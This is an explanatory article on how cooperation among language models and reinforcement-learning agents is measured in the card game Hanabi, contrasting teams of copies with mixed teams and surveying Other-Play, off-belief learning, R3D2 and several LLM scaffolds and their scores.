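# Measuring how well language models cooperate when their teammates are copies of themselves

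## What a test with copied teammates measures

A test of cooperation gives a team of two or more agents a joint task and records how well the team does. When the agents are language models (programs such as GPT, Claude or Gemini that produce text in response to a prompt), evaluators most often use the same model for every agent. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues observe in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) that most studies of collaboration between language models do this or add only a small selection of other models. The team's score partly measures how well the model cooperates, but it also depends on how similar the teammates are, and copies are about as similar as teammates can be.

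### Four copies at a Hanabi table

One team of copies consists of four instances, or separate runs, of OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 playing the card game Hanabi. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) ran teams of this kind in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, a study of 17 models. The four GPT-4.1 instances have the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. They also share a scaffold, which is the prompt, memory and tools that the evaluator gives a model so that it can play. No central program plans for the team.

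Each instance occupies a different seat and sees a different set of cards. Even with an identical prompt, two instances can choose different moves, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text and then draws one at random. Ramesh and colleagues left this randomness at each model's default setting. Other tests use a similar setup. In *Sanzaru* (2026), three agents run on one model but keep separate conversation histories, and each can perceive only certain kinds of message. A clone team is a team of separate instances of one language model, each with its own role and its own view of the game. A mixed team combines different language models.

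Hanabi is a game for two to five players who share a single score. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5. Each player holds four cards (five in games of two or three) and can see everyone's cards but their own. On a turn, a player gives a hint, discards or plays. To give a hint, the player uses one of the team's eight information tokens, names a colour or a rank, and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. A played card joins its stack if it is the next one in order; otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its last life, or when everyone has had one more turn after the deck runs out. Each card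 on a stack is worth one point, so the maximum is 25. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) sets out the published rules, under which a team that loses all its lives scores 0. Ramesh and colleagues instead let the team keep the points it had at that moment, as much other research on the game does, so their scores are not comparable with scores under the published rules.

The game tests cooperation because hints are scarce. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. Suppose no red card is on the table and a player holds one red card, the red 1. A teammate points it out as red. The hint tells the holder only the card's colour, but the holder can reason that the teammate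 probably wouldn't have used a hint on that card unless it were playable, and so plays it.

This is theory of mind, which means inferring what another agent knows, believes or intends and using that to predict its actions. The same play could also come from a convention, a rule for choosing or reading actions that works only if the partner follows it too. If both players follow the rule "when I point out a single card, play it", the player holding the card can play it without thinking about the teammate.

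### Reading a score table

Hanabi is a fully cooperative game, meaning that all players receive the same reward, so nobody gains by misleading a teammate. Each player sees only part of the game's state. Researchers formalise such games as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, which specify the players, the possible states, the actions and observations available to each player, the probability that a joint action leads from one state to another, and one reward function for the team. A player's policy maps the history of what that player has seen and done to probabilities for the next action. With two players, J(A, B) is the expected total reward when policy A is used in seat 1 and policy B in seat 2. In Hanabi, this amounts to the average final score over many shuffles.

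Self-play is a test in which the same model or the same trained agent fills every seat, and its score is J(A, A). Cross-play puts separately produced agents on one team. Because the seats may not be equivalent, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, average over both arrangements:

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A, B) + J(B, A)]

Two invented agents show how to read the results. Each scores 10 with a copy of itself and 2 with the other.

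| | A in seat 2 | B in seat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A in seat 1** | 10 | 2 |
| **B in seat 1** | 2 | 10 |

The self-play scores, on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, average 10. The cross-play scores, in the other two cells, average 2, which is 8 points lower. An evaluator who tested only teams of copies would report that A and B cooperate equally well and would have no reason to suspect that they cannot cooperate with each other.

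Such a table could come about in Hanabi. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained one agent, Rank Bot, that almost always points out a playable card by its rank, and another, Color Bot, that they rewarded for hinting colours. Neither habit is better than the other, but each depends on a partner who shares it. If the red stack has reached 2 and a teammate has just drawn the red 3, for example, Rank Bot hints "3". A partner with the same habit plays the card, but one used to colour hints might keep it.

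Under the usual interpretation, which Wolski and colleagues give, a small gap means that agents coordinate as well with unseen partners as with familiar ones, and a large gap means they rely on arbitrary conventions from training. The way the averages are calculated limits what they can show.

The gap is also zero when every cell in the table is 2, because agents that cannot play the game do equally badly with everyone. Wolski and colleagues therefore set a minimum self-play score before they compared partners, and 11 of their 22 versions of a training program fell below it. The averages can also hide unequal strength. If A scores 16 with itself, B scores 8 with itself and the two score 12 together, both means are 12 and the gap is zero, but A's team loses 4 points when B replaces a copy of A. B's weaker play causes this loss, which can occur without any clash of conventions.

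Cross-play measures zero-shot coordination, which is cooperation with an unfamiliar partner without earlier contact, agreement or joint training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, posed the problem for agents that learn by playing with copies of themselves. In their version, the designers may agree in advance on a general training method, such as Other-Play, but not on the strategies that come out of it. The agents then meet once, with no time to adjust their policies. Bard and colleagues proposed an easier test, ad-hoc team play, in which an agent first receives records of ten games played by its future teammates.

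How different two agents must be to count as "separately produced" is partly an empirical question. Researchers usually produce separate trained agents by running one program several times from different random starting points. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this understates the trouble that agents from independently written programs would have. Pairs from the same version of the program averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference, though the study covered only one game and one training method. This approach is harder to apply to language models, since they can play from a written description without any training on the game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, count two instances of one model with the same prompt and different roles as self-play, and two different models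 as cross-play. They concede that the distinction is less clear for models that choose one move at a time.

### Four sources of the same point

Suppose a player on a team of copies shows a teammate which of its cards is red, and the teammate scores a point by playing that card. At least four different things could have led to that point.

The teammate may have worked out from earlier hints and the visible cards that this had to be the red 3 the stack needed, which takes only skill at the game. If the evidence fell short of proof, the teammate may have reasoned about why the other player chose this hint. Both copies may instead happen to hold the convention that a newly hinted card is one to play. Or both may be willing to risk a life on about the same amount of evidence, so a hint that one considers sufficient is sufficient for the other, while a more cautious partner would have waited for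 a second hint. The team gets one point in every case, and the final score is only the sum of such points.

Skill is the easiest of these to measure separately, if the task has a one-player version. Davidson and colleagues had each model solve a maze alone, with the information split across two maps, and then with a copy of itself, each holding one map. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with the copy, so solo skill was not enough for the joint task. Hanabi has no solo version, because a player who could see all the cards would be playing a different game.

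*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) separates deduction from convention in another way. It computes the exact probability that a play will fail, given the hints the player has received and the cards in view. Players who use conventions succeed more often than this calculation predicts, and the paper calls this excess the convention gap. The gap helps show what a convention was and where players used it, whereas a drop in score after swapping partners shows only that one existed. The gap was larger in two collections of human games than for any of the trained agents in the comparison, so reliance on conventions is not peculiar to machines.

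A team can score well by following a shared convention, with very little theory of mind. HatBot, a hand-written program that Bard and colleagues tested, averages 22.56 points in five-player Hanabi. When it gives a hint, it uses a fixed rule to pick a recommended action for each of the other four players, turns the recommendations into numbers, adds them up and encodes the sum in its choice of hint. Each teammate can see everyone's cards but its own, so it can work out what the rule recommends to the others, subtract that from the total and recover its own instruction without guessing what the hint was meant to convey. A partner that does not know the code cannot recover its instruction this way.

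Reasoning about a partner also doesn't always carry over to a new one. Another program, SmartBot, tracks what every player publicly knows and uses this to anticipate their moves, but it assumes they all follow its own policy. With other partners it can reach impossible beliefs, such as that no combination of colour and rank is possible for a card in its hand. A language model could make a similar mistake by assuming that a teammate's hint means what it would have meant by the same hint. This method works well among copies, so a high score would not show whether the model can understand partners who think differently.

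Some direct evidence suggests that copies make similar default choices. Ramesh and colleagues asked the model Grok-3-mini several times for a move in the same position and then had it pick the best answer. Under their most detailed prompt, the answers were often nearly identical, and choosing among five of them raised the average score by only about 0.1 points. Players in a real game face different positions, so this does not establish how similarly they act, but it does make treating four instances as independent players risky. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that copies of one model fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent, so similarity can also lower a score.

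Replacing the copy with an equally strong stranger removes the advantages that depended on private conventions or shared defaults, while the agent keeps its skill. Some conventions are public, though. Human players learn Hanabi from written guides, and two different language models may both have learned the same rule from such texts. In that case, the score doesn't drop after the swap, even if neither model reasons about its partner. Knowing a public rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In a small version of Hanabi, Hayler and colleagues often saw the receiver of a hint assume that the giver was following the "Good Touch Principle", that all hinted cards will be played, when the giver was not.

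### Why evaluators still use copies

Cost is the most obvious reason to use copied teammates. With 17 models, there are 17 possible clone teams of four and 4,828 possible mixed teams, ignoring seat order. At ten games per team, that is 170 games against 48,280, and a single game typically takes 60 or more model calls. For larger teams, Bard and colleagues recommend a compromise, with the agent under test in one seat and copies of one other agent in the rest. This would reduce the number of mixed teams to 272 and keep conflicts between several unfamiliar partners from confusing the result. Davidson and colleagues restricted their mixed pairs to selected models to avoid a combinatorial explosion, and Hayler and colleagues cut back theirs because of cost.

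Teams of copies are also easy to retest under the same conditions. Ramesh and colleagues gave every model the same ten shuffles for each team size, so no model could benefit from luckier shuffles, though moves were still sampled at random. People are much harder to standardise. Bard and colleagues mention that players get tired, that some abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, and that they can leak information through their eye movements or the time they take to decide.

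Finally, copies also work together outside the laboratory. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents to work on a shared body of code at the AI company Anthropic. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. All 16 were instances of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). Hayler and colleagues note that providers may optimise their models to work well with their own instances. The diagonal of the score table is the relevant part for such a system, but a developer whose model will have to work with another company's model, or with a person, needs the cells off the diagonal.

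## How self-trained Hanabi agents failed with new partners

Researchers learned to distrust self-play scores by studying reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. Each agent was a neural network that started with random weights and was trained only on Hanabi. Over a very large number of games, a training program adjusted the weights to make moves that led to higher scores more likely. The agent's training partner was usually a copy of itself. "Self-play" refers both to this kind of training and to testing an agent with its own copies. Hu and colleagues trained twelve such agents for their Other-Play paper. In two-player Hanabi, the agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 points with their own copies and 2.52 with each other.

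Self-play had also produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) explains why it is safer there. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play may reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. If it does, each strategy guarantees its player at least a certain result against any opponent, including one it has never met. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because two agents can each learn a strategy that is optimal with a copy of themselves and still fail when paired with each other.

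### How "blue" comes to mean "play your first card"

A Hanabi agent might hint "blue" to make its partner play the first card from the left, whatever colour that card is (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023, *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*). A code like this can develop without anyone designing it.

At the start of training, the moves are close to random. Suppose that, by luck, playing the first card after a blue hint succeeds a little more often in early games than playing it after other hints. The training program makes that response slightly more likely. Blue hints now lead to higher scores when the partner's first card is playable, so the program also makes them more likely in those positions. The response then succeeds even more often, so the two changes reinforce each other. The same network usually plays both seats, so the giver and the receiver of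 the hint learn the code together.

Under the rules of Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, and so are the positions of cards in a hand. A run of the same program from a different random start could just as well end up with "red" meaning "play your second card", and it would score the same in self-play. But agents from different runs can misread each other's hints. In one pair that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner understood it as "play your second card".

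Codes can also build on other codes. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes how a player could signal that something else is more urgent by not playing a card that a partner has marked as playable. A partner who doesn't know the code for marking cards as playable can't understand that signal.

Yu and colleagues measured how much these agents depended on partners who resembled them. They trained ten agents with each of three self-play methods and tried all 900 pairings, including each agent with itself, for 10,000 games apiece. During play, they checked how often the partner chose the move a copy of the agent would have chosen. Teams scored higher when the partner matched the copy more often, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.91 depending on the method. Some of that correlation may reflect skill, since a weak partner both departs from the copy's moves and loses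 points.

### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem using a lever game with no hidden cards. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing.

An agent that trains with its own copy will settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1 rather than the one that pays 0.9. Which of the nine it settles on is random, so a separately trained agent will have settled on the same one with probability 1/9.

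| Lever the agent settles on | Expected score with a copy | Expected score with a separately trained agent of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine paying 1 | 1 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| The one paying 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first agent scores 0.1 points higher than the second in self-play but 0.79 points lower in cross-play. When Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), the self-play agents scored 1 point with their training partners but almost always failed with agents from other runs.

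The calculation assumes that the nine levers look alike. If they were numbered, two people might both choose lever 1 because it stands out. An option like this, which people or models can settle on without communicating, is called a focal point. Hu and colleagues deliberately rule out shared labels, so the only lever that stands out is the one with a different payoff.

### Training with shuffled labels

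Other-Play changes what the agent trains for. Ordinary self-play looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise the team's expected score, J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

E_φ [J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a random symmetry of the game, meaning a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, and E_φ is the average over all of them. In the lever game, the symmetries are the ways of rearranging the nine equal levers. If the agent pulls one of these, its relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, and the expected score is 1/9. No rearrangement moves the 0.9 lever, so pulling it earns 0.9 every time, and training now favours it.

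In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. In every training game, each agent sees the colours in its own random arrangement. A hint that one player gives as "blue" may reach the other as "red", so a code that depends on blue stops working and training no longer reinforces it. A hint still correctly identifies the cards of the hinted colour, because the recolouring applies to the cards as well as to the hints.

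Hu and colleagues tried this with an existing training method called SAD, both alone and with an auxiliary task in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable, discardable or neither for certain. For each combination, they trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three random seeds each, and had every pair play 10,000 two-player games.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
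|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, while the cross-play scores span almost 20. The best agent trained with both additions also did better than an older self-play agent in a small test with human partners.

The 2.52 is an extreme result from agents that differed in network design as well as in seed. The older agent in the human test averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed, but Hu and colleagues had picked it for its high cross-play score. Yu and colleagues' own ten SAD agents averaged 14.12 in cross-play. In their experiments, Other-Play lowered the average for all three training methods. SAD's fell to 11.35, but the drops for the other two were small enough to be chance.

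Shuffling the colours also leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works just as well after recolouring. The choice between hinting colours and hinting ranks remains arbitrary, because no relabelling turns a colour into a rank. Most Other-Play runs produce agents that hint ranks, which is how researchers obtained Rank Bot. In the off-belief learning paper, Hu and colleagues report that Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 points with each other in two-player games but only 4.05 with Color Bot.

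### Reading hints literally

Off-belief learning addresses the interpretation of hints directly. After a hint, a player should revise its beliefs about its own hand by Bayes' rule:

P(hand | hint) ∝ P(hand) × P(partner gives this hint | hand)

Conventions affect the last factor. If the partner hints "blue" mostly when the first card is playable, then a blue hint is evidence that it is. Off-belief learning trains the agent as if all past moves had come from a partner acting at random. A random partner is equally likely to give the hint for every hand that matches it, so the factor cancels. The agent then learns only the literal content of the hint, that these cards are blue and the others are not.

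The agent still assumes that its partner will play sensibly from now on. If it expected future moves to be random too, it would have no reason to give a hint, since nobody would use it. To combine the two assumptions, the training program draws a possible hand from a separate network, which has learned what hands are likely if the past moves were random. The program tries the agent's move on this imagined hand, continues the game with the current policy, and trains the agent on the result. A blue hint never makes a playable first card more likely in these imagined hands, so the agent gains nothing from using the private code.

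This gives a "level 1" agent, which uses facts but draws no conclusions from a partner's choice of hint. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. For instance, the level 1 agent first hints a card's colour or rank, whichever is more likely to reveal something playable, and a level 2 agent can draw conclusions from that order. Hu and colleagues prove that, in theory, each level has a single solution given the one below it, whatever the random seed.

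They tested this in three-player Hanabi by training ten agents per method and forming cross-play teams from three different runs.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 6.62 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 0.11 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 0.36 |

Level 1 scores 3.46 points less than Other-Play in self-play but 3.05 points more in cross-play. It also shows that Hanabi players can score about 20 without conventions, even if they never consider why a teammate chose a particular hint, as long as they share and use facts well.

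The higher levels regain most of the missing points by reintroducing conventions. Fukushima and Puphal found that level 1 agents' plays fail only 1.57 percentage points less often than the literal information predicts, compared with 21.68 percentage points less often at level 5. The higher levels' conventions develop from the same starting point in every run, so separately trained agents mostly end up with the same ones. This shows that conventions don't have to hurt cross-play.

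Such agreement holds only among agents trained in the same way. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) later included the level 4 agents from the two-player game in a wider comparison. These agents scored about 24.1 with each other, but only about 3.6 on average with ordinary self-play agents.

### A self-play agent whose separate runs agreed

Sudhakar and colleagues introduced R3D2, an agent that plays from a written description of the game. Earlier agents received the position as a long string of bits and chose from a fixed list of moves. R3D2 receives sentences listing the hint tokens, the stacks and the visible cards, and its possible moves are also short pieces of text. A small pre-trained language model, TinyBERT, turns both into numbers, and the rest of the network estimates how many points each move will lead to. Unlike GPT or Gemini, R3D2 doesn't write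 anything or reason in words. It learned Hanabi by ordinary self-play, without Other-Play or off-belief learning.

In two-player games, R3D2 agents from three separate runs scored between 23.6 and 23.7 with each other, the same as with their own copies. Ordinary self-play agents in the same study scored between 11.7 and 18.8 with agents from other runs.

R3D2 agents trained for one team size could also play well in teams of another size. A network with a fixed input and a fixed list of moves has to be rebuilt when a player joins, whereas R3D2 only needs a longer description as its input. In games of three, four and five players, R3D2 agents from separate runs averaged more than 15 points together, although their scores fell as the teams grew. A version trained on all four team sizes scored between 20.5 and 21.8 with its own copies in two-player games, slightly less than the version trained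 only on two-player games.

R3D2 did much worse with agents from other training methods. The two-player specialist scored between 5.3 and 11.5 with them, and did best with the off-belief agents. R3D2's advantage over its rivals depends on the partner, although Sudhakar and colleagues describe it as more robust. It averaged about 7 points with Other-Play agents, while the ordinary self-play agents averaged about 15 with the same partners.

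Sudhakar and colleagues credit R3D2's better play with agents from other training runs to both its written descriptions and its flexible handling of moves. An intermediate version that read text but chose from a fixed list of moves did better with such partners than the original bit-string agent, but worse than R3D2. They suggest that text helps because the descriptions of two positions that differ only in colour are nearly identical, so the network treats the positions alike without any shuffling of colours.

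Another possible reason is that the runs appear to have started from the same pre-trained TinyBERT, which could have steered them towards the same conventions. The paper compares pre-trained and random starting weights only on how fast the agent learns, not on how well separate runs cooperate. The near-perfect agreement also needs replicating, because there were only three runs per method.

R3D2 is evidence against blaming self-play itself. Self-play rewards any code that both copies share, so something else determines which of several equally good codes an agent learns. If it is the random seed, separate runs learn different codes, but if it is the input format or the starting weights, they may all learn the same one. In the lever game, if a shared bias led agents to the same one of the nine levers, they would earn 1 point with each other, which is more than Other-Play achieves. The auxiliary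 task in the SAD experiments also supports this view, since it raised cross-play scores by 15 points while the agents still trained only with themselves. Wolski and colleagues cite further evidence that cross-play depends on ordinary training settings, such as how strongly the program rewards varied moves.

### Separate runs and separate instances

These results don't transfer directly to language models, because "cross-play" means something different for them. The Hanabi agents came from separate training runs, whose different random seeds could lead to different weights and so to different conventions. Instances of one language model share weights from a single training run. Random sampling during play only selects among moves those weights already make likely, so any convention in the weights is available to every instance. To reproduce the comparison between seeds, a developer would have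 to train the whole language model again.

Cross-play between language models usually means pairing two different models, which may differ in training data, network design and skill. This makes it more like pairing agents from different training methods, the test in which R3D2 and the off-belief agents did badly. But language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so they share words such as "blue" and "first" and perhaps some published conventions. If they have never trained on Hanabi, they also haven't gone through the feedback loop that produced the "blue" code. Hayler and colleagues tested language models on small games with the same kind of arbitrary choice, including Cat and Dog, from the off-belief learning paper.

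## Seventeen language models playing Hanabi with their own copies

In the largest test of language models on Hanabi, Ramesh and colleagues formed teams of two to five instances of the same model. Each model normally played 40 games with a given scaffold, ten shuffles for each team size.

Eight of the 17 models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. They are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 3 Mini, DeepSeek R1 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The other nine, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answer directly.

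The study appeared in 2026, but its models date from about mid-2025 or earlier. A 2025 workshop paper, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?*, already presented results for 17 models. Newer models have played Hanabi, but under conditions too different for their results to update the study's scores. Hayler and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 play a small version with three colours and three ranks. *The Convention Gap* (2026) paired GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and a Qwen3.6 model with a rule-based program, with two changes to the standard rules.

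### Three scaffolds and one red hint

Ramesh and colleagues call their three scaffolds Watson, Sherlock and Mycroft. They differ mainly in who keeps track of what the hints have revealed.

Suppose Player 2 holds a yellow 2 and a red 5, in that order, and Player 3 gives a hint that points out the red card. The hint also reveals that the first card isn't red. On later turns, the prompts contain the following:

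| Scaffold | What Player 2 reads about its own cards | What Player 1 reads about Player 2's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The second card is red | Player 2 knows that the second card is red |
| Sherlock | The second card is red; the first could be yellow, green, white or blue | Player 2 knows both of these facts |
| Mycroft | The second card is red, plus any notes Player 2 made | Only the notes that Player 1 made |

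Knowing what a card is not can determine whether it is safe to play. Suppose the red stack has reached 3 and the other four have reached 1, and a later hint tells Player 2 that its first card is a 2. A red 2 would lose the team a life, but any other 2 is playable. With Sherlock, Player 2 can see in the prompt that the card isn't red and can safely play it. With Watson, Player 2 receives no history and can't rule out a red 2. With Mycroft, Player 2 can rule it out only if it noted that the card wasn't red when the red hint came.

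In Mycroft, each player has its own notes from its previous turn and updates them when it moves. The notes contain the state of the game when they were written, the player's deductions about what every player knows, a rating of each possible move and the reasons for the move it chose. Teammates don't see each other's notes, so Players 3 and 4 may have different ideas of what Player 2 knows. When someone plays or discards a card, the other cards in that hand change position, and every player has to renumber them correctly.

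Besides the deductions, Sherlock adds ​strategy advice, the number of copies of each card and an instruction to calculate probabilities before moving, all of which Watson lacks. In a side experiment, Ramesh and colleagues had Grok 3 Mini play one five-player shuffle ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 12.2 points with Watson and 16.1 with Sherlock. They also tested a prompt from *SPIN-Bench*, a collection of planning and social games that Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) assembled for testing language models. This prompt supplies the same kind of deductions as Sherlock, and the average with it was 14.5. When Ramesh and colleagues deleted the deductions from this prompt, the average rose to 15.4. One shuffle is little evidence, but the results suggest that much of Sherlock's advantage comes from its fuller explanation of the game.

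### Scores with copied teammates

With Sherlock, the best reasoning models averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25. Grok 3 Mini scored highest in teams of three (18.0) and four (17.4), while o3 beat it by half a point in teams of two. Even with Watson, reasoning models generally scored above 13, while non-reasoning models mostly scored below 10. Scores tended to fall as teams grew.

Ramesh and colleagues estimate that experienced human players score about 18 to 23 points. They collected 80,699 results from BoardGameGeek, a website where hobbyists log their games, and found that the best models scored at about the 25th percentile. People who log their games probably play more than most, and regular groups may have agreed on conventions, so the models were probably being compared with practised teams.

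The level 1 off-belief agents, which take hints only literally, score about 2.5 points more than Grok 3 Mini in teams of three. A language model could therefore gain several points just by making better use of the facts it has.

Some of the errors had little to do with teammates. One model played a green 5 when the green stack was at 2 and claimed this would add three points. Others chose a move they had rated lower than an alternative.

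Sherlock lowered the scores of every non-reasoning model except Mistral Medium 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1 points on average and Grok 3 lost 3.9, often because these models used up their lives sooner. Ramesh and colleagues believe that the instructions about probability confused the models. The answer format may also matter. Watson asks for the reasoning first, but Sherlock asks for the move ratings first, so a non-reasoning model has to rate the moves before it has worked anything out. Ramesh and colleagues expect that asking for the reasoning first would raise these scores, probably back to the Watson level.

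Models also had distinct playing styles, which teams of copies never combine. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives and then became cautious, sometimes too late to save the third. Grok 3 Mini consistently avoided losing lives.

### Losing track of the game

Ramesh and colleagues tried Mycroft with the best reasoning models. Compared with Sherlock, o3's average score fell by about 1.2 points and Grok 3 Mini's by 2.1, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7. The deck shuffles were the same in both, and each model still played with its own copies, so a less compatible partner can't explain the drops.

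Close to half of Grok 3 Mini's lead over o4-mini with Mycroft seems to come from record-keeping rather than cooperation. With Mycroft, Grok 3 Mini averages 14.9 and o4-mini 11.3, a gap of 3.6 points. Adding back the drops gives about 17.0 and 15.0 with Sherlock, where the game program keeps the records, so the gap shrinks to 2.0 points.

The notes support this explanation. Ramesh and colleagues had a language model judge the notes from five-player games against the game program's record. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gave Grok 3 Mini's deductions 0.571 for accuracy and o4-mini's 0.325. However, the judge was another instance of o4-mini, and its ratings cover only five shuffles.

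Playing with poor notes can be worse than playing with none. o4-mini scores only about 0.6 points less with Watson than with Sherlock, and roughly 3 points more than with Mycroft. Watson's prompt has no history, but its list of what each player has learned directly from hints is always correct. With Mycroft, a mistake in the notes goes into the next prompt and can mislead the player again.

Tracking and cooperation are still hard to separate, because some of the notes are about teammates. If Player 1 forgets that Player 2 already knows about the red card, it may waste a token by hinting it again. Ramesh and colleagues saw such redundant hints when they left teammates' knowledge out of the Watson prompt. Remembering what a teammate has heard is a simple form of theory of mind, and Mycroft tests it along with ordinary bookkeeping. The extra work may also affect the results, since a small model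 that they later trained read about twice as much text per turn with Mycroft as with Sherlock and wrote about a third more.

Even with Sherlock, the best teams fall 7 to 10 points short of a perfect score. Unlucky shuffles, faulty probability estimates and careless discards may explain some of the gap, and misunderstandings between teammates may explain some too. Ramesh and colleagues tried to reduce the misunderstandings by splitting each turn among several instances of Grok 3 Mini. One instance inferred the teammates' intentions from their past moves, others considered questions such as which discards were safe, and a final instance chose the move. In five-player games with Sherlock, this scored 0.8 points more than having the model choose among five of its own answers. In two-player games, speculation about the partner made the results erratic, with one game at 23 points and a few below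 10, so Ramesh and colleagues removed the instance that inferred intentions.

### Explaining a hint to a copy

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Hanabi*, tried to measure directly how well players understand each other's hints. They tested 14 models in teams of five copies, with 30 to 50 games per model. A player who gave a hint also wrote down its reason for the hint and predicted how the receiver would interpret it. The receiver wrote down why it thought the other player gave the hint. After the game, another language model rated how well these statements matched.

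Models whose receivers identified the giver's reason for a hint more accurately tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 14 models. The correlation between score and how accurately the giver predicted the receiver's interpretation was 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a hint matters more than predicting how a partner will understand it. With so few models, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. Both correlations could also reflect general ability, since a more capable model probably writes better explanations and plays better.

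Using copies makes the ratings hard to interpret. If a model tends to explain every hint of "1" by saying that the card is playable, the giver's and receiver's statements will match even if the receiver hasn't thought about the giver. An evaluator could separate understanding from similarity by having each model interpret hints from other models.

A close match also didn't guarantee good play. Receivers running on Llama 3.3 70B scored 82 out of 100 for identifying the reason, but their teams averaged 1.8 of the 25 possible points in Hanabi. Qwen3-30B's receivers scored lower, at 73, yet its teams averaged 4.9 points.

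### One Grok 3 Mini among o4-minis

Ramesh and colleagues ran one test with mixed teams, using Mycroft and putting a single Grok 3 Mini on a team with one to four o4-minis. They report that this raised the average score by about 1.7 points over teams of only o4-minis. The mixed teams therefore averaged about 13.0, between the 11.3 of the o4-mini teams and the 14.9 of the Grok 3 Mini teams.

The two models do not seem to have hindered each other, based on a rough calculation. Grok 3 Mini filled half the seats in teams of two, a third in teams of three, and so on, an average of 32%. If every seat contributed equally and the models worked together as well as copies do, the mixed teams should gain about 32% of the 3.6-point gap, or 1.2 points. They gained slightly more. The difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign of the collapse seen among self-trained Hanabi agents.

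One explanation is that both models can work out what an unfamiliar partner is doing and adjust to it. Another is that they share conventions because both learned from similar guides and discussions about Hanabi. A third is that neither relies much on conventions. With Mycroft, o4-mini loses many points because it keeps poor records, so replacing one o4-mini with a better record-keeper could raise the score even if both models only read hints literally.

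A game from Hayler and colleagues' small version of Hanabi supports part of the second explanation. GPT 5.2 held a playable red 1 and a yellow 1, which was useless because the team had already played that card. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to draw attention to the red card, but the hint applied to both cards. GPT 5.2 reasoned that a cooperative partner wouldn't hint a card the team no longer needed, so both cards had to be playable. It played the older card, the yellow 1, and the team lost its only life.

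GPT 5.2 used a human convention, the Good Touch Principle, but Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that broke it. The game is also evidence against robust cooperation, because GPT 5.2 was wrong about what its partner would do. A single game can't show how often this happens, and these two models are newer than the ones in the mixed-team test.

All three explanations predict that a team of Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini will score somewhere between the two teams of copies, so this pair's score can't show which is right. Testing several pairs of equally strong models would help, because a low score for one pair could then point to clashing conventions. An evaluator could also add a partner with unusual habits, such as Color Bot, or disguise Hanabi under new names so that models are less likely to recall guides to it. Ramesh and colleagues call their evidence preliminary in the body of the paper, but in the abstract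 they make the general claim that cross-play performance "scales smoothly with model capability".

### One model, two very different scores

In two-player Hanabi, DeepSeek R1 averaged 6.0 points in Yao and colleagues' study and 14.2 in Ramesh and colleagues'. It got the higher score with Watson, the most basic of the three scaffolds, so extra help in the prompt doesn't seem to explain the difference.

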